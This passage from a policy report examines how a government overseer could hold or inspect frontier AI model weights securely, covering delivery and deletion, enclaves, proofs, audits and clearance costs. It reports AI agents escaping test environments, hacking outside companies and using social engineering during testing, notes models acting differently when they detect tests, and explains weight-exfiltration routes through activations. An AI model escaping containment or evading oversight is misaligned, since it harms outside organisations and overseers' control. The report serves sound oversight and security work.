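| Requirement | Why it takes so long | Government's head start |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded building | Shielding and protected power are hard to add after construction | Many agencies have secure rooms, though these may lack the power and cooling that AI chips need |
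| Secure chips | Designers have to include the protections before manufacturing starts | Very little, because agencies buy the same chips as companies |
| Reliable suppliers | Buyers have to check manufacturers and their subcontractors | A Pentagon programme, Trusted Foundry, vets chipmakers and could supply some parts |
| Vetted staff | The host needs a system for investigating and monitoring people before it hires them | Security clearances and experienced investigators |

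An agency that starts building only when a worrying model appears will miss the 30-day window for testing it.

### From delivery to deletion

Custody begins at the company, which encrypts the weights and copies them onto a drive. The standard requires encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the weight enclave's limit on outgoing data. It allows network links between other parts of a protected site, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure even two devices would protect a long-distance link from a capable state. A guarded courier is simpler for a single two-terabyte delivery.

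The company should send the decryption key separately from the drive, since a thief who gets both has the model. It should also send a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, so the agency can check that the file arrived intact. Neither measure protects a spare drive that the company forgets about, or an unencrypted copy left on the machine that prepared the delivery.

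The next step is to load the weights onto AI chips, or accelerators. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the two-terabyte model needs at least ten chips. Fine-tuning can require several times as many, but a test facility would still be far smaller than a data centre that serves the public, so it would be easier to guard.

Ideally, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside accelerators that run only software with an approved digital signature. Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the computer's main processor, and that chipmakers' security promises don't cover physical attacks. The agency should also test a sample of the hardware before using it, because someone who tampered with a chip at the factory could bypass every later defence.

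Another weakness is the equipment that administrators use to restart machines and update their software remotely. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that an intruder who controls this equipment can spread through a whole cluster. A small test facility could disconnect most of the equipment and have two people make changes by hand.

The standard creates more difficulty once testing starts, because it bans interactive programming inside the weight enclave. Engineers have to test and sign every program before it can run there. Researchers have to fine-tune a model and study its internals inside the enclave, and they usually decide on the next experiment after seeing the last result. If each change needed a new review, a 30-day test might include only a few experiments. The agency could instead approve a set of tools in advance and let testers change the settings and training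 examples.

The standard also requires the host to screen incoming data for jailbreaks and poisoned training examples, and to quarantine anything suspicious. A company needs this protection for a model it will keep using. But a tester's prompts are often jailbreaks, and the training examples used to recover a hidden ability would look poisoned. The agency would need an exemption for test material, which would be reasonable if it used the tested copy only for testing.

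Someone can still leak the weights by cleverly combining approved tools, as in the earlier example of copying a table one column at a time. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only fixed bundles of operations that engineers have verified.

Fine-tuning also creates more copies. Researchers regularly save the model during training, and FAI describes each of these checkpoints as a portable copy. Twenty full checkpoints of the two-terabyte model would take up 40 terabytes, and a thief would need only one of them.

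To get results out, testers have to send them past a hardware limit on outgoing data. Suppose the agency wants no more than 1% of the model's size to be able to leave during a 30-day test:

0.01 × 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 20,000,000,000 bytes

20,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7,700 bytes per second

That is more than 1,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a team of testers, including the model's chain of thought. But it is far too slow for activations. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers, the activations for a single token take up

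100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes

At 7,700 bytes per second, these would take more than four minutes to leave the weight enclave. Testers would have to analyse activations inside it and take out only their conclusions.

Small secrets, such as a working jailbreak, would still fit within the limit, so a person should read everything before it leaves. Roughly three billion words of the model's answers would also fit, and a competitor could use them for distillation. The agency should therefore lower the limit when it doesn't need the capacity.

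Deletion is the step with the least guidance. The standard mentions erasing data automatically when a device detects tampering, but has no procedure for destroying a borrowed model at the end of a test. A sensible procedure would keep every stored copy encrypted, destroy the keys, and then shred the drives while someone from the company watches. The agency would have to turn off automatic backups beforehand and account for every checkpoint.

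This can prove that the agency destroyed every copy it recorded, but not that nobody made a secret one. The best evidence against a secret copy comes from the earlier steps. If the limit on outgoing data worked, at most 1% of the model could have left over the network, and if guards searched everyone at the door, probably nobody carried the rest out. A company should ask to see records of the data limit and the searches as well as the shredded drives.

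### Keeping the model in

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment by exploiting a zero-day, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). It broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at other organisations, which PBS reported. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to human error and says the two companies' cases were not equally serious.

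Both companies had relaxed their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models attacked real systems while trying to complete their assigned security tests. An overseer measuring capabilities would also run models with relaxed safeguards.

Britain's AISI, a government tester, has already had similar trouble. It gave models internet access and turned off their cyber safety filters, but did not tell them to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds that a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during AISI's testing. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6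 December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their escapes and could open investigations that month.

An isolated network would stop a model from reaching outside companies, but some defences against theft do little to prevent escape. If outgoing data were limited to 7,700 bytes per second, stealing the weights would take more than eight years, but a harmful 100-character command could leave in about a hundredth of a second. The model's output should therefore leave only as text for people to read, never as instructions that a connected machine will carry out.

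The facility also has to isolate the model from the government's other secrets. A model that is skilled at breaking into computers and has few safeguards should not run on a classified network that holds weapons data or hacking tools. The agency should run the tests on a separate network, with practice targets that contain nothing valuable. Someone with the authority to shut down the machines should monitor the tests as they happen, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic went unnoticed at first.

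Tests on a closed network are less realistic. The model can't search the real internet, and it may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are artificial. Testers could run the final, realistic tests on a version with its normal safeguards, but they would learn less about the most dangerous version.

The SL5 draft has no measures specifically for models that work against their operators. Thiergart and colleagues expect to add some later and say that many of the defences against spies also apply to such models. For example, they want shielding partly because an advanced model might be able to communicate through the radio signals its hardware gives off.

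### Secure weight modules

A better device could reduce how many people and programs the facility has to trust. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant box that would store a model's weights and do all of its computing inside. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, who ranked the module eighth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

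Banks and governments already keep encryption keys in similar boxes. A user can ask the box to perform a task with the key, but can't ask for the key itself. A weight module would likewise accept a prompt and return an answer, but not the weights. It would have no operating system to hack and no general-purpose commands for copying memory, and it could erase the weights if someone tried to open it. Before sending the weights, the developer could check remotely that the module was genuine.

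Nobody has built a weight module yet. Encryption boxes contain fairly simple chips, but a weight module would have to hold something as powerful as an AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues report estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. Its designers would also have to decide who controls the keys. For a government test, the developer and the agency could each hold half, so that neither could load or change the weights alone.

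The module would not stop distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem. They suggest, among other things, limiting what the module reveals, for instance by withholding the chain of thought and most of the probabilities. An overseer would then lose some of its most useful evidence.

An overseer would also be unable to fine-tune the model, because the proposed chip only runs finished models and can't change their weights after loading. A weight module would suit an agency that needs to ask secret questions over a long period, but one that wants to fine-tune a model to test for a suspected hidden ability would have to use a different design or accept the risks of ordinary chips.

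### Commercial models on classified systems

Los Alamos has shown that the first steps of custody, delivering and installing the weights, are practical. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Moving Venado to a classified network that August cut off some ongoing scientific projects, Vox reports.

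Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the Venado supercomputer, so the model has many more users than a test would need. After a year, Los Alamos reported that the laboratories were using AI models on Venado more than before. No theft has been publicly reported.

The Pentagon is trying something similar on a larger scale. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The networks are at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which supports more restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't make clear who will hold the weights. Two of the eight companies, Microsoft and Amazon,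 already run classified cloud services for the government, so a contractor might hold them.

A developer has good reasons to offer a customer better terms than an overseer. The customer pays, and usually wants the finished product. OpenAI had released o3 to the public a month before it delivered the weights to Los Alamos, so a theft would have harmed it less than the theft of an unreleased model. An overseer may want an unreleased model with its refusals removed, and permission to retrain it. The customer also welcomes the company's engineers when something breaks, but an overseer may want to keep them away from the tests.

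An overseer's request is in one respect easier to accept than a customer's, because the overseer could promise to use its copy only for testing and delete it within weeks. A customer wants to keep the model for as long as it is useful and to use it for its own work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's agreements, which followed the department's dispute with Anthropic, allow "lawful operational use".

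The closest precedent for a government overseer holding model weights is the testing of AI models for nuclear weapons risks. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Government experts therefore can't ask their hardest questions through a company's ordinary service, and most of the company's engineers can't read the answers. Anthropic has said that it placed a version of Claude in a top-secret environment so that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration could test it. Its public account doesn't make clear whether the agency or a cloud contractor held the weights.

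The agency also used the results to write a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, whose staff built a classifier from it to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. An agency that tests for other dangers could do the same, so a company could fix a problem without seeing the secret questions that revealed it.

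### Choosing a host

The main candidates in the United States are NIST, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories.

| Host | Security | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Weakest. It mostly does unclassified work, and its parent department has had several breaches | Strong on testing AI models and writing security standards | Strongest. It has little use for a model beyond testing |
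| NSA | Strong against outsiders, but it has lost hacking tools | Strongest on hacking | Weakest. It wants to use the models itself |
| National laboratories | Strong, with cleared staff and experience of holding weights | Strongest on nuclear weapons, with good knowledge of biology | Mixed. They are customers and research partners of AI companies |

NIST has the right purpose and knows what good security requires. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes its draft guidance on AI data centres, which covers distillation and supply chain threats. But NIST would need a new building and more staff, and CAISI's small budget would have to cover the facility as well as the testing.

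The NSA could probably protect the weights from a foreign state better than any other agency, and it approves the encryption devices that protect classified networks. But developers would have to trust that a copy held for a safety test would never reach the NSA's own hacking teams, and a secret agency can't easily show outsiders that it has kept the copy from them.

The laboratories have the most relevant experience and can do tests that other hosts can't. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with OpenAI to study people without expert training using AI to engineer insulin-producing bacteria in a real biology laboratory. A competitor of OpenAI might worry about that partnership. It might also worry that a private contractor runs Los Alamos, because the Trade Secrets Act mostly doesn't cover contractors' employees.

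A national laboratory is probably the best host, with CAISI in charge of the tests. The laboratory would keep the weights in a separate room on a separate network, away from Venado and the weapons data. CAISI would choose the tests and write the report, so the people judging the model would have no use for it afterwards. The NSA could supply encryption devices, search the network for intruders, and send specialists to run hacking tests at the laboratory without taking its own copy of the weights.

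This arrangement would bring in staff from three agencies, and CAISI's testers would need security clearances. The agreement with the developer should name the people who can access the weights, ban any use except testing, and set penalties for laboratory employees who leak.

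## Inspecting a model without taking a copy

An overseer that never takes a copy of the weights doesn't need a shielded building to store them. It can inspect the model by sending staff to the developer's offices, working through an interface the developer runs, putting the model and the tests together inside a protected processor, or asking the developer for a mathematical proof of what the model did. These methods differ a good deal in what the government can find out and whom it has to trust.

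### Secrets on both sides

Overseers have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure testing protect the developer and neglect the tester. They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private, and R the information that it needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

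P(developer) ∩ R(overseer) ≠ ∅ and P(overseer) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. The overseer may need to see the model's internals. The developer needs to know that the testers are staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch them work, which reveals the tests.

Some test questions are classified, and others could leak into the training data of the developer's next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models examined.

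An overseer may also want to hide its methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that used steering wheel position, speed and other clues to detect official emissions tests, and controlled their exhaust properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

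Most outside testers currently send their questions through the developer's own interface. They rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions, which they cannot check. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Developers may be able to help testers find more if they can see the tests. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have done so if it had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers know their own models best, but would rather give testers more information about the model than give developers the tests. That seems right for a government overseer, at least until testing ends. The overseer can then explain enough for the company to fix a problem, as the American nuclear agency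 did with its list of warning signs for Anthropic.

### Working at the developer's offices

An agency that suspects a model of hiding its hacking abilities could send testers to the company with practice networks for the model to attack and examples of successful break-ins. The company would give them a room, computers connected to the model, and an engineer to answer questions. The testers would prompt the model, retrain a copy of it, and read the training records. A security officer would check the notes and results they took with them when they left. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies in much this way.

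In-person inspection is the most flexible of the four methods because inspectors can change their plans halfway through. They can also ask an engineer why a training run failed, which they can't do through an interface. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document review rooms, escorts and visitor vetting. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to show anyone. The overseer would want a say in which system writes the summary, since a model suspected of hiding its abilities is a poor choice to summarise its own training records.

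Microsoft has let governments inspect its source code since 2003, and it opened special centres for the purpose in Redmond in 2014 and Brussels in 2015. Visitors read the code there without taking a copy home. This may reassure a government that Windows has no deliberate back doors, but a visit can cover only a sample. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code. A reviewer who checked 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would get through 50 million lines in

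50,000,000 ÷ (500 × 2,000) = 50 years

Microsoft also had less to lose than an AI developer would. After the SolarWinds hackers viewed some of its source code in 2020, Microsoft said its products' security did not depend on keeping the code secret, which an AI developer couldn't say about its training methods.

The main weakness of on-site work is that the company owns the machines. It can record every prompt, and the testers have to take its word that the computer is running the right model. Classified questions would need a secure room and a computer that the company's staff can't examine. The agency could bring its own computer, load the weights onto it inside the company's building, and leave the drives behind to be destroyed. This would keep the weights on the premises without showing the company the tests. The two sides would still have to agree on who inspects the computer on its way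 in.

### Interfaces that keep the weights back

The agency could also work remotely, sending its requests to an interface that accepts more than prompts. It might upload 20 examples of successful break-ins and ask for a copy of the model to be trained on them, or ask for the model's activations as it attempts a task. The developer's computers would run these requests and return answers or measurements, but never the weights. This is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed.

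Much of the software already exists. AISI's *vLLM-Lens* can read and alter a model's activations as it runs, even for very large models spread over many processors. In AISI's tests on a single processor, it was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives. AISI built it for models anyone can download, but a developer could put something similar behind an interface to a closed model.

The difficulty is deciding what to return. A tester who can choose the numbers that enter one of the model's tables can copy the table a column at a time, as an earlier example showed. A tester who can only watch could also copy it. Let W be the table, X the numbers that enter it for many different tokens, and Y the numbers that come out. Then Y = WX, and with as many independent tokens as the table has columns, the tester can calculate

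W = Y X⁻¹

A table with 10,000 columns would take about 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and somewhat more in practice because of rounding. This is one reason Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a main route to theft.

A safer interface would return activations from only one point in each layer, since the calculations between one layer and the next are much harder to reverse. It would be safer still to return only the results of an analysis. To train a probe, for example, the agency could upload labelled prompts and get back the probe's accuracy and its 10,000 or so parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 20 kilobytes, compared with two megabytes for the activations of a single token.

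The interface protects the developer well but gives the overseer little protection. The developer can read the examples the agency uploads, so 20 examples of break-ins would show fairly clearly what the agency suspects. The agency also has to trust that the interface runs the real model. This method suits routine tests of a cooperative company, which probably make up most of an overseer's work.

### Secure enclaves

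A secure enclave can hide the tests from the developer and the model from the overseer at the same time. It depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone verify the processor's signatures. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. The processor also takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and signs the result. This record, called an attestation, lets someone in another country check what the machine is running before sending it anything secret.

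That is enough to protect a customer from a cloud company. In a test with secrets on both sides, each side also has to be sure that the other's software won't smuggle anything out. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the overseer agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
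2. Each side checks the attestation.
3. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs them. The overseer sends the questions and the code that scores the answers. Both use encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain redactions, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

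In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a very small trial from 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and AISI on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a public model from 2019 whose largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions.

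The trial worked. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the other 96% of the time preparing the test and agreeing to it. The tester could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read AISI's test code but not the dataset.

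In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first two tests to put real secrets at risk, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

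The protection had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. AVERI agreed to run some code it couldn't inspect, because rewriting Google's software to use only open functions would have taken too much work. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation in Google's own cloud. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker conspire, but here the cloud company was also the developer, so AVERI was partly relying on Google to vouch for a system that kept secrets from Google. A government could avoid this reliance by using a different cloud company or its own machines.

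Model size is another limit, because the test ran on only one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples would need at least 25 such processors, and Trask and colleagues describe running the system across many machines as the next step.

Hiding the answers from the developer also keeps it from noticing when a tester misuses the model. This does little harm with an ordinary model, but a dishonest tester could get weapons instructions from a model with reduced safeguards. The agency would have to supervise its own testers closely.

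### How much enclaves slow the work

For ordinary questions and answers, enclaves now slow a model very little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a slowdown of less than 10% on a small model running on one H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reduced the slowdown to between 1% and 3% on Nvidia's newer B200, though standard software was 30% to 40% slower until they configured it properly. Both work for Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in a low number, but their results fit the earlier ones.

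Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested reading a model's internals inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight processors. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the testers were also reading activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave. Normally the AI processor replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. AISI's vLLM-Lens, the tool for reading activations, has to turn the recording off, so hundreds of separate instructions cross the encrypted link from the main processor.

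Most of the delay comes from the tool. On another model, McCann-Sayles and Verma timed the same job at 0.445 seconds without the tool or the enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool made the job take about three and a half times as long, and the enclave added 38% to the time with the tool alone. An overseer with a month to test a model could tolerate either delay.

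Exploration is a harder problem than speed because each new program needs approval from both sides. *INTCC* (2026) calls the fixed security model of enclaves "inherently incompatible" with interactive work and proposes a design that would let people issue new commands from outside the trusted part of the system. Until such a design is ready, enclaves are better suited to running a finished set of secret questions than to an investigation.

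Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated enclave hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have largely accepted this weakness in return for speed. So the developer shouldn't house an enclave that holds the government's classified questions, and a government that houses one needs nearly as much physical security as it would to hold a copy of the weights.

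NIST is nonetheless working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

### Cryptographic proofs

A mathematical proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without the overseer having to trust hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the overseer's prompt and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The overseer can check the proof without having the weights.

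These systems avoid repeating a huge calculation by checking it at random points. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying tables W and X gives Y. The checker picks a list of random numbers, r, and tests whether

Y r = W (X r)

This takes far less work than multiplying the tables again, and if any number in Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real systems use more elaborate versions of the idea, partly so that the checker doesn't need W.

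*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one processor. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At public prices it costs about 6.4 cents, so proofs for 10,000 answers of that length would cost about $640. Proving times have fallen quickly. *ZKTorch* (July 2025) needed 1,398 seconds for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, though the two systems don't prove exactly the same thing.

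Sable is unsuitable for closed models because its proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would give the weights away. Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and that by default a proof covers only a single token of the answer. Its commitment can serve a limited number of batches. A later design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes that limit by adding fresh random numbers to every proof. It also requires the developer to store an encoded form of the weights that takes up about 32 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is

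1,000,000,000,000 × 32 bytes = 32 terabytes

or 16 times the size of the model, and the developer would have to guard this file as well.

Proofs can also cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so at the same rate a trillion-parameter model would need 34 to 39 hours. A complete proof, from the random starting weights to the finished model, could confirm that a company had never trained the model against a monitor of its chain of thought, but nobody has published one for a frontier model.

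A proof stops the developer from faking an answer, but the developer still sees the prompt because it has to run the model. For an overseer, this is the biggest drawback. Proofs also need exact arithmetic, which normal models don't use. Solberg's exact version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time on a standard text, so a test of the exact version might not apply to the product unless the developer served that version to customers.

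### Whether customers get the same model

The company could show the overseer one model and sell another under every method, including custody. Britain spent years on a similar problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined its source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, and from 2014 a board led by British security officials supervised their work.

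The centre found many flaws, so the access was real. But in 2018 the board reported that the centre could not link the code it had inspected to the software running in British networks. Huawei's process for converting source code into a working program was too disorderly for inspectors to repeat it and compare the results. The board said it could offer only limited assurance about the risk to national security.

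An overseer can check that the AI weights it tests are the same ones that serve customers by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running both the test and the public service in enclaves and comparing what they contain. It says this is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but that current hardware is probably not secure enough for rival countries to rely on.

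The fingerprints often won't match for innocent reasons, because developers commonly adjust a model between the outside test and its release. A mismatch doesn't show whether the company fixed a typo in its training data or added a new ability. Even identical weights can behave differently with a different system prompt, filters or tools. If the overseer tested a reduced-safeguard model, it also needs evidence that this version differs from the product only in its safeguards.

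A simple check is to repeat some of the tests on the public service. Suppose the tested version completed 310 of 500 tasks, or 62%. If the outcomes vary randomly, the margin of error for the difference between two runs is up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. The public version could therefore complete 30 more or 30 fewer tasks by chance. This would expose a crude substitution, but not a model that behaves differently only after a secret trigger.

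Proofs could catch a company that switches models selectively. Suppose it uses an undeclared model for 1% of its answers. The overseer collects answers through ordinary customer accounts, picks 500 at random and demands a proof for each. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

At Solberg's price, the 500 proofs would cost $32, though proofs for a frontier model would cost more. The company would have to serve a provable version of its model to everyone, which no major developer is known to do.

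*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device attached to AI processors that could confirm which model a test ran on and show that the company ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. That would help with models a company uses internally for months before release, but the device is still a proposal.

### Auditors as go-betweens

Another way to protect both sides' secrets is to trust a third party with them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to agree on the intermediary.

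Private auditors could inspect the model instead. Brundage and colleagues want them to have access to staff, models, training processes and records of computer use. The auditors would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. A government would then get the findings without holding the training recipe. METR already does something like this at Anthropic, though the heavy redactions in its October report show how little may reach the public.

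The secrets would still exist in another place, and a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than a national laboratory. The most familiar problem is that an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an official "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that supervises the accountants of public companies.

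The United States is about to try a version of this without most of those protections. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that uses the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If the government wants to rely on the audits, it should at least have a say in choosing the auditors and the right to read their full reports.

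### What each method allows

An overseer could combine methods, using an interface for routine tests, an enclave for a fixed set of secret questions, and a visit to read the training records. Custody is hardest to replace for a long investigation that the company mustn't watch, though the overseer's own computer on the company's premises is a close substitute.

| Method | Prompting a reduced-safeguard model | Fine-tuning | Reading activations | Tests hidden from the developer | Checking training records |
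|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on the overseer's own computer | Yes |
| Interface | Yes | Yes, but the developer sees the examples | Yes, with limits on what it returns | No | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Possible, but slow if each change needs approval | Yes, though so far only on open-weight models | Yes | Only with searches agreed in advance |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, with the developer running the prompts | Not yet practical at frontier scale | No | No | Only specific claims, and so far only for small models |
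| Full custody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer hands them over too |

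## What security adds to the cost of oversight

Custody costs an agency far more than the other ways of inspecting a model, mainly because the agency has to pay for a guarded building whether it tests four models a year or 40. The agency would pay its testers' salaries under any arrangement, so they don't count as a cost of security. Security also takes time, and some of the money and time comes from people outside the agency.

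### Prices and waiting times

American intelligence agencies call a room that meets their rules a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost of building a large one at about $500 per square foot, and says that small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a similar industry estimate of $350 to $1,000. The Pentagon's standard building prices, published in the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026), leave out cybersecurity, electronic security systems and the installation of intrusion alarms, which account for much of a SCIF's high cost.

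Even after a secure room is built, an official has to accredit it before anyone can work in it, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a training course for Navy engineers (Lynch and Heup, 2024). The process starts at the planning stage, when the agency has to show that it needs the room and that no existing one would do. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) calls accreditation times "uneven and unpredictable". An August 2025 draft amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required a report giving the average time and listing every request that had waited more than 30 days. An AI developer may launch its model before the room is accredited.

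The government is also slow to approve people:

| Measure | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor applicants, from start to finish | 243 days | 197 days |
| All agencies, from start to finish, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Investigation stage only, fastest 90% of cases | 60 days | 40 days |

The contractor figures, from ClearanceJobs, are the latest averages and cover every case. A Top Secret application takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The figures for all agencies come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, which notes that the government first gave the Secret figure as 104 days and later changed it to 92 without explanation. All these numbers are approximate, because inspectors have found inaccurate and inconsistent clearance data at several agencies, according to GAO, the federal audit office.

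Even so, a hacking specialist who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a 30-day test began would get an answer, on average, about seven months after the test ended.

Agencies can shorten the delay in two ways. The first is to let people start work after a preliminary decision, based on partial checks, while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of new workers start this way. But the government's target for most high-risk preliminary decisions is 45 days, which is still longer than the test, and it doesn't have to meet that target until the end of fiscal 2028. A developer might also object to a partly vetted tester working near its weights. The second and better way is to borrow people who already have clearances, since moving a vetted worker within the War Department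 takes about two days. To do this, an overseer needs a list of cleared specialists in advance.

### One model, three arrangements

Suppose five testers spend 30 days on the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples. That is about 21 working days each, or 105 staff-days. If a tester costs $1,000 a day, which is about $220,000 a year including benefits, the work would cost $105,000 without any security. With security, the cost is

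cost per evaluation = yearly fixed cost ÷ evaluations per year + staff-days × daily cost × (1 + security overhead)

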